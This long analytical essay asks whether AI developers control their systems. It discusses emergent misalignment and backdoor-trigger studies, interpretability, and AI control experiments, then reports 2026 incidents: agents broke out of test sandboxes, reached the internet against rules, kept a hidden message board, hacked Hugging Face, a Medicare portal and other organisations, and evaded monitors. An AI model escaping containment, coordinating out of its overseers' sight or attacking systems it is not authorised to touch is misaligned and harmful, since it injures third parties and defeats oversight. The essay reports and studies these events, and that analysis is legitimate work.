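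Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who had written the checkers program, replied that September. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he says that a machine has no will and that, apart from rare malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He adds that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

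Samuel kept to this view. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Samuel (1981) reviewed an older paper in which Wiener had been much calmer. In 1952 Wiener had thought that the danger from machines lay in human stupidity, not in any independent will, because machines were so much simpler than brains. Samuel noted that computers had since closed much of that gap, but he thought that Wiener's earlier conclusion was still valid and that Wiener's later fears had proved "largely unjustified".

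Samuel was right about a good deal. By 1981, computers had done little of the harm that Wiener feared. A modern AI system also doesn't need a will of its own to run, since every step it takes is arithmetic that people programmed a computer to do. The weakness in Samuel's argument is the phrase "put in", because people can put something into a machine without knowing it.

In a Taipei Times essay, Campanella, who thinks AI's future is in human hands, describes how AlphaGo, a system built by Google's DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go in 2016. One of its moves looked like a mistake but proved highly effective, and Campanella says no human player would have devised it. DeepMind had supplied the rules, records of human games and a way for the program to improve by playing itself. In Samuel's sense, the move came from what DeepMind had put in, but nobody at DeepMind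 could have predicted it.

That was harmless because the surprising move served DeepMind's purpose, which was to win. Samuel's reply gives no reason to expect that a machine's surprising moves will generally serve its makers' purpose. An aim can follow from the programmer's rules and still be one the programmer would reject, as with Wiener's war game.

Wiener's argument about speed is less general than he made it sound, because it applies only to a machine that is already acting. A company that has just trained a language model can spend months testing it and decide not to release it. Speed matters more once the company lets copies of the model carry out long tasks faster than any supervisor can follow.

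### How developers train a model

Samuel at least chose the factors his program weighed and could say what each one meant, which developers of language models don't do. They begin with a network, a long series of multiplications and additions that turns text into a probability for every token that might come next. The weights in those multiplications start as random numbers, so the first predictions are worthless.

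The developers then need a score. Most training begins with text that people have already written, so the correct next token is known. If the network gave that token a probability *p*, its error, or "loss", is

$$L=-\ln p.$$

If the model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.1, the loss is about 2.3, and if it gives a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 0.7. The training program calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Later stages work similarly but score something else, such as whether a person liked an answer or whether code passed its tests.

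A network with only two weights, *a* and *b*, shows why a good score leaves so much open. Suppose it receives two numbers, *x* and *z*, and its output is

$$ax+bz.$$

In every training example, *x* and *z* are both 2, and the correct output is 6. The weights start at *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, so the first output is 2, which is too low. Because the two inputs are always equal, the procedure raises both weights by the same amount each time. It ends with *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, which gives 6. Had it started with *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, it would have ended with *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, which also gives 6.

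Both networks have a perfect score, and no test in which *x* equals *z* can distinguish them. But when *x* is 2 and *z* is 0, one network outputs 4 and the other outputs 2. The developer wrote every line of the training program and chose all the data, but the accidental starting point determined which network resulted.

The agent that learns to write persuasive reports instead of finishing its tasks is an example of the same problem. Developers can and do add examples of persuasive reports on unfinished tasks, but they have to think of that possibility first.

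Anyone can work out what a model with two weights does by reading them. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta published in 2024, has 405 billion. Reading one weight a second, without sleeping, would take nearly 13,000 years and teach the reader very little, because a single weight means almost nothing without the others.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, make it a central point of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that developers grow AI systems instead of crafting them. Engineers understand the procedure that adjusts the weights, but they did not write the resulting behaviour, so they can't find the line of code responsible for a threat or a lie. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is far more hopeful about AI but describes its development in almost the same words.

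Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a system trained towards one goal will probably end up with others. Their best-known comparison is with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes and produced creatures who enjoy artificial sweeteners. The two-weight network supports part of this argument, since it shows that networks with different inner rules can get a perfect score, but it doesn't show that the differences will be large or deadly. Farmers grow crops without specifying each cell, and most of the crops are fit to eat. The comparison also leaves out that developers, unlike evolution, can examine what they have grown and train it again.

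### A result that surprised researchers

An experiment from February 2025 is striking evidence that developers sometimes can't predict the effects of training. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues described an effect of training that they had found by accident while studying something else.

The team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples, in this case 6,000. In each example, a user asked for help with code, and the reply contained a security hole without mentioning it. None of the examples were about politics, power or the place of AI in the world.

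The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans, and it gave a bored user dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to those eight questions. On a wider set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%, so the 20% figure comes from questions that brought out the effect unusually well.

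In control experiments, models trained on secure code for similar requests did not go wrong, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause the problem. Nor did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The insecure code itself mattered less than the apparent willingness to slip it to someone who hadn't asked for it. A model trained to go along with harmful requests also behaved differently from the insecure-code models, which often still refused such requests but volunteered hostile views.

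In another version, the replies contained insecure code only when a particular marker appeared in the user's message. The resulting model gave misaligned answers less than 0.1% of the time without the marker, but commonly with it. A developer who did not know about the marker could have tested the model thoroughly and found almost no misalignment.

Other researchers soon reproduced the effect. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes work in which bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports each had the same result in models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. A tiny change to the weights was enough. Betley's team published a version of their study in *Nature* in January 2026 and reported misaligned answers in up to half of cases for a newer model.

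Before releasing the first results, the team showed AI researchers a list of possible findings, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. Evans said the researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the admiration for Hitler and the hostility to humans. They were rating listed findings rather than making their own forecasts, and people who heard about the experiment beforehand might have guessed some of the results. Still, the researchers were specialists and had the relevant facts in front of them.

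Yudkowsky said he would not have predicted the result either. He also thought it might be the best AI news of the year so far, because it suggested that a model's good traits are linked, so that training for one might bring others with it. The result that most undermined the idea that makers understand what they build may therefore also be a reason to hope that AI can be controlled.

There is also hopeful evidence. In June 2025 researchers at OpenAI reported that a pattern of activity inside the model, which they called a "toxic persona", largely controlled the effect. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples mostly reversed the effect. Within about four months, people had noticed the fault, partly explained it and found a remedy, whereas the first two steps took more than twenty years on Guam.

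Developers cannot yet predict this damage well. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that it is broad but uneven, with some questions drawing much worse answers than others. A model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training could partly predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. If that holds up, developers might get some warning of where planned training will do harm, but only for questions they had thought to ask.

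### What interpretability can read

The OpenAI result came from interpretability, research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei wrote that outsiders are often, and rightly, alarmed to learn that developers don't understand how their own systems work. He wanted interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027.

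One obstacle to understanding a network is that a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers address this by training a second network to break the activity down into "features", patterns that each go with one recognisable concept. Amodei reported that Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in one of its mid-sized models, but he guessed that even a small model might contain a billion or more. When researchers strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations, which was good evidence that the feature helped cause what the model wrote.

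Researchers can also follow a calculation through a model. In March 2025 an Anthropic team traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, added 36 and 59. One route through the network estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one. That explanation was false, so developers can't find out how a model works just by asking it.

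The team said their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then it captured only part of the calculation, and a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours of work. Later that year, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic explained in great detail one very small skill of the same model, starting a new line at the right point in text of a fixed width. The model tracks how many characters it has written and compares that count with the length of the line.

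Complete understanding may not be necessary. In another experiment from March 2025, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. This supports the view that inside access makes AI developers safer than people who face a wild animal. However, the teams knew that there was something to find, and the biologists on Guam lacked that knowledge for a long time.

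According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, a 2026 study found that narrow fine-tuning leaves readable traces in a model, which researchers can find by comparing its internal activity before and after the fine-tuning. An outsider might therefore be able to tell what someone had recently trained a model to do.

Showing that a model contains nothing dangerous is much harder. A feature for deception is evidence that the model represents the concept, as any model trained on stories about lying probably does. If researchers find no plan to deceive, the method may simply have missed it. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued in May 2025 that interpretability would not reliably find deceptive AI, and that developers should treat it as one safeguard among several. Later that year, his team said it had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer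 models completely to more limited problems where it could measure success.

Developers would most like to have a list of a model's aims that is guaranteed to be complete. None of this research comes close to providing one. Even if Anthropic met Amodei's target for 2027, that would cover most problems but not all.

### Understanding and control come apart

Amodei exaggerated when he called this degree of ignorance about a technology essentially unprecedented. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but nobody could explain how it relieved pain until 1971. People had bred dogs for more than ten thousand years before Gregor Mendel published his work on inheritance in 1866. Chemists and breeders could get much of what they wanted without knowing why their methods worked.

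Astronomers understand eclipses well enough to predict them centuries ahead, but they can't stop them. An engineer has both understanding and control of a lift, since she knows why it stops at the third floor and can make it stop at the fourth. Guam's biologists had neither in 1975, when they didn't know what was killing the birds and couldn't have stopped it even if they had known.

Developers' failure to understand their systems does not prove that they can't control them, though people who worry about AI sometimes draw that conclusion too quickly. Understanding does not guarantee control either, though that is just as easy to assume. Even if interpretability succeeded completely, a company might learn precisely why its model was dangerous only after it had published the weights, when it could no longer recall the copies.

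Control requires feedback, which Wiener illustrated with locomotor ataxia. A patient with this condition may have good muscles but can't stand up because he gets no sense of where his limbs are. Dog breeders knew no genetics, but they could see which dogs bit people, and that feedback on the trait they cared about was enough to control it.

Problems arise when feedback misses something. Doctors could see that aspirin brought down fevers, but its link to Reye's syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal illness in children, was harder to see. Health authorities did not warn parents about it until the 1980s, after more than eighty years of use. AI developers are in much the same position. They have fairly good control over behaviour they can observe and measure, but much less over faults that are rare, hidden or hard to judge.

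### Would partial control be enough?

An optimist can accept all this and say that it doesn't matter much, because employers don't understand their employees' brains either. A bank can guard against dishonest cashiers without examining their neurons. It limits what a cashier can do alone, counts the money and asks for two signatures on large payments, and these checks are enough for most banks to survive.

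I think this is the best reply that defenders of authorship have, and researchers have tested a version of it. In *AI Control* (2023), Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, assumed that a capable model might be working against them. They had GPT-4 write programs and told it, for the test, to hide flaws in some of them. A weaker, trusted model looked for suspicious code and rewrote it, and people could check only a few programs. Combining these checks was much safer than simpler arrangements, and it did not require anyone to understand GPT-4's internals or make it honest.

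The experiment covered short programming problems, with a known kind of sabotage and a saboteur that was not much more capable than its monitor. Partial control would have to cover much more than this to protect people from serious harm more generally.

Control would have to cover acts that nobody can undo. A company can tolerate a thousand badly written emails more easily than one deleted archive, so the average quality of an agent's behaviour is a poor guide to whether the control is good enough. Control would also have to cover every copy of the system that can do such things, including copies that customers have set up with permissions the developer never imagined.

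Another problem, raised by Wiener, is speed. If an agent carries out two commands a second and a supervisor needs five minutes to notice a problem and stop it, the agent will have carried out 600 commands by then. If the 200th destroys something irreplaceable, the damage happens after 100 seconds, before the supervisor can stop it. A better monitor might cut the five minutes to one. It would be safer still to block that type of command until a person approves it, because the protection, like an animal's shell, would then not depend on how quickly anyone notices the danger.

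Approval only helps if the person can judge what they are approving. A manager can check a cashier's work by counting the money, but someone who has to approve 300 lines of code they don't understand may approve all of it, particularly if the last hundred requests were fine. Wiener made a similar point with a clever Greek slave and his less intelligent Roman master. The master had complete legal authority, but Wiener thought the slave must often have dominated him.

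Partial control is therefore probably enough for many uses of AI, where mistakes are visible and reversible. It becomes less reliable as people give systems more authority and harder work, because missed mistakes do more harm and checking gets harder. The point at which partial control is no longer enough depends partly on how developers behave, which the unauthorised acts of 2026 tested.

### Makers who had less control

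Authorship also comes in degrees, which the comparison between AI and wild animals tends to hide. The gorillas' ancestors gave rise to humans biologically, but without intending or choosing to. The people who carried the brown tree snake to Guam made choices about what cargo to ship, but they did not choose to introduce the snake.

The cane toad is a more uncomfortable case, because people brought it to Australia on purpose. In 1935 government sugar scientists in Queensland imported about 100 toads from Hawaii, bred them, and that August released some 2,400 of their young to eat the beetles damaging sugar cane. The toads were no use, because the adult beetles fed high on the cane, out of reach, and the grubs lived underground.

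Meanwhile, the toads spread. They are poisonous, and Australian predators such as the northern quoll, a small carnivorous marsupial, had never met a toad. Many quolls ate one and died. In this case the predator was naive, which shows that naivety about unfamiliar species is not limited to prey.

Walter Froggatt, a retired entomologist, warned the scientists that the cane toad might become as great a pest as the rabbit. The federal government stopped further releases for a time, then let them resume in 1936. Australia now has an estimated 200 million or more cane toads.

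| Who brought it about | On purpose? | Chose its traits? | Could test it first? | Could take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestors of gorillas | No | No | No | No |
| People who carried the snake to Guam | No | No | No | Not in practice |
| Scientists who released the cane toad | Yes | Only by choosing the species | Yes | Not once it was breeding |
| AI developers | Yes | Partly, through training | Yes | While they hold every copy |

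The toad is only a loose analogy for AI. The scientists chose an existing animal and a place to release it. They couldn't make its skin harmless, limit its diet to beetles, or correct it after release. An AI developer can try to do the equivalent of all three, and can discard a bad first version and train another.

The toad shows that acting on purpose adds very little understanding or control by itself. Queensland's scientists knew which animal they were releasing, where and why, and they could have checked beforehand whether it could reach beetles at the top of the cane. After the release, toads at the front of the invasion evolved longer legs, and by the early 2000s the front was moving about five times as fast as it had in the first decades.

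## How quickly unauthorised acts by AI agents were recognised in 2026

AI agents are harder to watch than the toads in Queensland, whose spread anyone there could see. In 2026 it emerged that agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission, in some cases months earlier. No developer had told its agents to attack these organisations, and most of the agents were being tested at the time.

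The cases show how quickly people recognise harm from AI when they have had plenty of warning. For years, researchers had discussed the possibility that agents might break out of a test, and the companies employed people to watch for it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where AI developers share models and data. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the company had caught an intruder in its systems earlier that week. The company recognised the intruder as a system of autonomous AI agents and had used its own AI to work out what they did. But it did not know whose agents they were, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

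The agents were OpenAI's. According to its technical report, they were taking a test of hacking ability in a closed environment. They got out and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, looking for material that would help them pass. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to odd, seemingly unrelated activity on its internal systems. Investigators then found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had saved. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack, and OpenAI told the public the next day.

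OpenAI therefore took nine days from the first break-in to trace it to its own agents. But the recognition lag is measured from the first sign of harm, which came much earlier. On 8 May an agent in training tried to reach the internet because its task was impossible offline. That attempt failed, but by 26 May other agents had succeeded. Around then, a team at OpenAI saw that agents had accessed the internet, which was forbidden, and had improvised a message board to leave each other notes.

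On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to the hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the agents crashed an internal service, staff discovered that the agents had taken control of it. Staff shut the agents out, fixed the weaknesses they had found and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents were on the internet again the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some of the signals could have led to an earlier response. It says that in early July the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered. Somebody at OpenAI had noticed the problem in May, but the recognition lag continued because the people who could have stopped the tests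 had not.

If the loss to be prevented is the break-in at Hugging Face, the response window closed on 11 July, 46 days after 26 May. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on day 55, so it fails the test before adding any time for a remedy:

$$L=55>46=W.$$

Starting the count on 8 May adds 18 days to both sides and changes nothing.

However, *L* could reasonably end on 5 July (day 40), when OpenAI's responders accepted that agents had broken into one of its own systems. That left six days to prevent the attack. On this reading, OpenAI recognised the danger in time but chose a remedy that didn't work, which is level 2 naivety. This reading seems fairer to the staff who responded on 5 July, though it's no more reassuring about the company.

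The delay may also have made the agents more prone to unauthorised acts. Those that built a new message board on 8 July used a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier board and the internet access were available. The model may have learned this behaviour during that training, though OpenAI does not claim that it did.

OpenAI already had an automatic reviewer in its commercial products that could have helped, but the tests ran without it. When OpenAI later ran it on records of the incident, the reviewer flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions.

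### The Medicare portal

In June, an agent entered a part of the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal that was closed to the public. OpenAI had asked it to research public spending on medicine, and it found a way in after the portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, refused it some information. It obtained aggregate statistics and the names of internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records.

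Nobody in Australia noticed when the agent entered the portal at about 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June, eastern Australian time (still 18 June in California). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the responsible minister released on 23 November. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began a review of billions of training and test runs, during which its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August.

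On 10 September, 83 days after the act, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. OpenAI had taken up to 54 days to find the incident and at least another 29 to report it. The company said it had not reported the incident sooner because it was "validating and investigating the facts" (ITPro, *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*).

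That explanation is weak, because OpenAI could have warned the agency first and investigated afterwards. The company has more or less conceded this. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for its response as well as for the intrusion. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that it is "better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*).

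The Australian government also had delays. Staff at Services Australia first saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard about the intrusion on 19 September, nine days after the email. Meanwhile, the agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. The prime minister told the public on 24 September, as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports.

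The portal therefore remained exposed for 88 days after the agent got in, and for at least 34 days after OpenAI's security team recorded the incident. A criminal who found the same weakness could have used it throughout that time. The portal held nothing very sensitive, so the delay probably did little harm, but OpenAI would have done much more harm by waiting as long to report a weakness in a hospital's systems.

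### What Anthropic and Google disclosed

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the search began on 23 July and eventually covered 141,006 test runs. By 24 July Anthropic had found three incidents in which its Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. It notified the organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July.

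The earliest of the three incidents happened in April. In each, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected. *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (O'Neill and Ghaffary) reports that neither Anthropic nor the organisations had noticed anything.

Anthropic took about a day to find incidents it had overlooked for three months, because it had kept transcripts of the tests, whereas Guam's biologists had no record of what the snakes had eaten in 1965. Such records are an advantage of authorship, but they help only when someone has a reason to read them, and Anthropic's reason was another company's accident. The case therefore also supports the claim about shared warnings, since that company's public admission led Anthropic to discover its own incidents within three days.

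One defence worked without anyone recognising that an AI was involved. A Claude model published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 outside systems ran it. The registry's automatic security checks removed the package after about an hour, long before Anthropic knew about it. The checks limited the damage without having to identify the attacker, as an animal's shell does, but they were too slow to protect those 15 systems.

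After its first account, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The first search had missed some transcripts, and staff found the incident in August while collecting material for outside investigators. They then searched about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million picked out by an initial scan and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

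Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it had called the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models seemed to believe that everything they attacked was part of a simulation. After rerunning parts of the incidents with altered evidence, it decided that it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. It now thinks they tended to explain away signs that the targets were real, and pursued their task recklessly. Anthropic found the acts in a day but took weeks to reach this explanation. The explanation matters for choosing a remedy, because closing an internet connection fixes a faulty set-up but doesn't make a model less reckless.

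Much less is known about Google, which confirmed in September that its Gemini model had entered outside systems during security testing. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news report, says the incident happened in May and affected three companies. Anthropic's January incident was earlier, although the report calls Google's the first known case of its kind. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* also lists Gemini among the models involved but gives no date. Neither report says when Google found out, so it might have known for months or only for days before confirming the incident.

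| Case | Date of act | Who noticed first | Developer knew | Affected party told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | Knew of the attack already; learned its source on 20 July | Attack on 16 July, source on 21 July |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 19 June (18 June in California) | OpenAI | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
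| Anthropic, first three incidents | April at the earliest | Anthropic | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | Anthropic | August | Date not published | September |
| Google, three companies | May | Not published | Not published | Not published | September |

### Delays measured against AI progress

These delays range from days to about eight months, whereas people on Guam took 27 years to accept that the snake was responsible. But AI systems change much faster than a snake population grows, so a month's delay may matter more with AI. One way to allow for this is to measure each delay by how much more capable AI agents became during it.

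The usual measure comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. It records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to a model. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^k},$$

where *t* is the time the task takes a person and *k* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's "time horizon" is *h*, the length of task at which its chance of success is one half. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later.

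If the horizon doubles every *D* days, it grows during a delay of *d* days by a factor of 2 to the power *d*/*D*. With a doubling time of four months, or about 122 days, OpenAI's 83-day delay in telling Australia gives

$$2^{83/122}=2^{0.68}\approx 1.6.$$

By the time OpenAI sent its email, the best agents could probably handle tasks about 1.6 times as long as in June. Using 84 days gives the same rounded figure.

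The doubling time is uncertain. Anthropic has put it at roughly four months, and the UK's AI Security Institute estimated 4.2 months for a stricter version of the measure that requires 80% success. METR's January figures were 89 days for the period since 2024 and about 196 days for the period since 2019, which would make the growth 1.9 or 1.3 times instead of 1.6. In March METR corrected its method, which lowered the horizons of some recent models by up to a fifth. It also considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few long tasks. The most capable models in the 2026 incidents were probably above that limit, so the figure of 1.6 assumes that an earlier trend continued.

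Even after this adjustment, people recognised the AI cases faster than the snake. Guam's snakes doubled in number about every 1.75 years, so the 27-year lag covered about 15 doublings. OpenAI's delay over Medicare covered less than one doubling of AI time horizons, and the roughly eight months between Anthropic's January incident and its disclosure covered about two. The comparison is rough because the number of snakes was itself the danger to the birds, while a time horizon only measures ability.

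An agent that can complete tasks 1.6 times as long is not 1.6 times as dangerous. METR's tasks have clear goals and can be scored automatically, and a model may fail half the tasks at its horizon. Harm also depends on what an agent can reach, what it is inclined to do and who is watching it. The Medicare agent did little damage because the portal contained little worth taking. Anthropic's models used basic, well-known techniques and could reach outside organisations only because someone had misconfigured the tests. Greater ability would have made little difference to what the portal contained or how the tests were set up.

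More capable models may even be less dangerous. Anthropic tested several models in a simulation of one of its incidents. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the original incident, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about this result because the newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the situation was simulated. They might behave better or worse on the real internet.

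An old warning becomes less useful as agents become more capable. A developer that learns in September what its agent did in June may already be running a more capable agent, which might get past a safeguard that would have stopped the earlier one. Agents that can work for longer without help may also do more before a supervisor steps in. Both effects shorten the time people have to respond, but nobody has measured by how much.

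### Why the known delays look short

The figures in the table are biased towards short delays. A case appears there only if someone recognised it in 2026, so no delay can run past the end of the record. An unauthorised act from March that nobody discovers until 2029 will be missing from any comparison made this year.

Suppose that agents commit one unauthorised act a month for a year, and that people recognise half of the acts after one month and the other half after 24 months. At the end of the year, every known case has a delay of one month, so an observer would conclude that recognition is fast, although the true average delay is 12.5 months. Agents capable of these acts have not existed long enough for a delay like Guam's to have appeared.

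Nor can anyone say how many cases remain hidden. Ecologists estimate how many animals they have missed by searching twice. If the first search finds *a* animals, the second finds *b*, and *m* of them turn up in both, the estimated total is

$$N\approx\frac{ab}{m}.$$

Anthropic's first search found three incidents, and its second found the same three plus one more. The capture-recapture formula therefore estimates a total of 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, which would mean Anthropic had found them all, but it works only if the searches are independent and every case is equally easy to find. Anthropic designed the second search after learning what the first had missed, and relied on AI for both.

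An AI reviewer can also make the same mistake repeatedly. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. These monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident, which worries the company most, because they accepted the model's reasoning that it was attacking a simulation. Such monitors might miss every case in which a model wrongly concluded that it was doing no harm. Anthropic's live monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour but were not in place when the incidents occurred.

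Victims do not reliably notice these acts either. Hugging Face noticed its intruder, but it is an AI company with AI tools for investigating attacks. Services Australia noticed nothing, and neither did the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July. Ordinary businesses are probably more like these three than like Hugging Face.

More cases have already come to light. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens of other incidents of agent misbehaviour across all the major AI companies, and that it wants developers to log such incidents systematically. Britain's AI Security Institute reported one from its own testing of Mythos 5, separate from Anthropic's four. In Australia, the prime minister first spoke of Medicare and three other websites. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI had notified the government of a sixth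 by October, though an agent may visit a site without breaking into it. OpenAI is now reviewing tests back to November 2025, so the review will not cover anything its agents did earlier.

A rising count of incidents is partly good news, since it shows companies are looking for them. But a company that looks hard will seem to have more dangerous agents than one that doesn't. Anthropic found its fourth incident because it searched again, and a less careful developer could have stopped at three and appeared safer.

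Outside investigators can check whether a company's account is honest, but they depend on the access the company gives them. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report says so. Six days is enough to examine a known incident but hardly enough to look for unknown ones. Anthropic has since agreed to let METR investigate for at least eight weeks and read transcripts from outside the periods when the incidents happened. METR might find cases that Anthropic missed, if Anthropic kept the transcripts.

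## Whether recognised danger has changed what developers and governments do

Finding more incidents helps only if companies and governments then do something that works. Otherwise they are at level 2 of the naivety ranking, like prey that recognise a predator but respond in the wrong way. By the autumn of 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies were publicly describing the dangers of their own products, so they had evidently recognised them, but they could still respond badly or do too little.

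### What OpenAI stopped

Once OpenAI had traced the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents, it immediately stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then let some resume under tighter controls. It also paused reinforcement learning (a later stage of training, which scores a model's results) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August.

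OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September. But Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller-scale training, other research and work on customer products continued during the pause.

OpenAI slowed down partly because of the break-in and partly because of Astra, its next flagship model. Astra had done so well in hacking tests that on 7 August the company said it could not rule out "critical" ability. A model is critical under OpenAI's rules if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements.

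OpenAI used the time to fix a serious gap in its monitoring, which had not covered every training and test run in which models used tools. It now requires that coverage for its more capable models. It aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In July OpenAI took nine days to trace the attack to its agents, so responding within an hour would be a big improvement. Still, an agent that runs two commands a second could run 7,200 in that hour.

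On 20 September, almost five weeks after OpenAI described these repairs, a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI contained the incident and paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the public learned of the resumption only on 23 October, three weeks later.

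During the September pause, OpenAI told teams of its agents to try to break out of their closed environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses before it resumed training. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research found more weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes.

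OpenAI's response was incomplete but not useless. The August repairs did not keep a model off the internet in September, and in that respect they resemble a level 2 response, in which prey repeat a defence that doesn't work. But OpenAI caught the second escape much sooner, and then attacked its own defences to find out what was wrong with them.

The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the scope it was authorised to work in. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had reported that the original Astra never went after off-limits targets in tests modelled on the Hugging Face attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, did so in 56% of them. The original Astra's good behaviour in those tests was evidently a poor guide to how the next version would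 behave in others.

Shelving a release protects customers and the people those customers might harm. It would not have protected Hugging Face, because the agents that broke in there were still being tested. A company worried about such accidents has to restrict what it does with a model before release.

### What Anthropic held back

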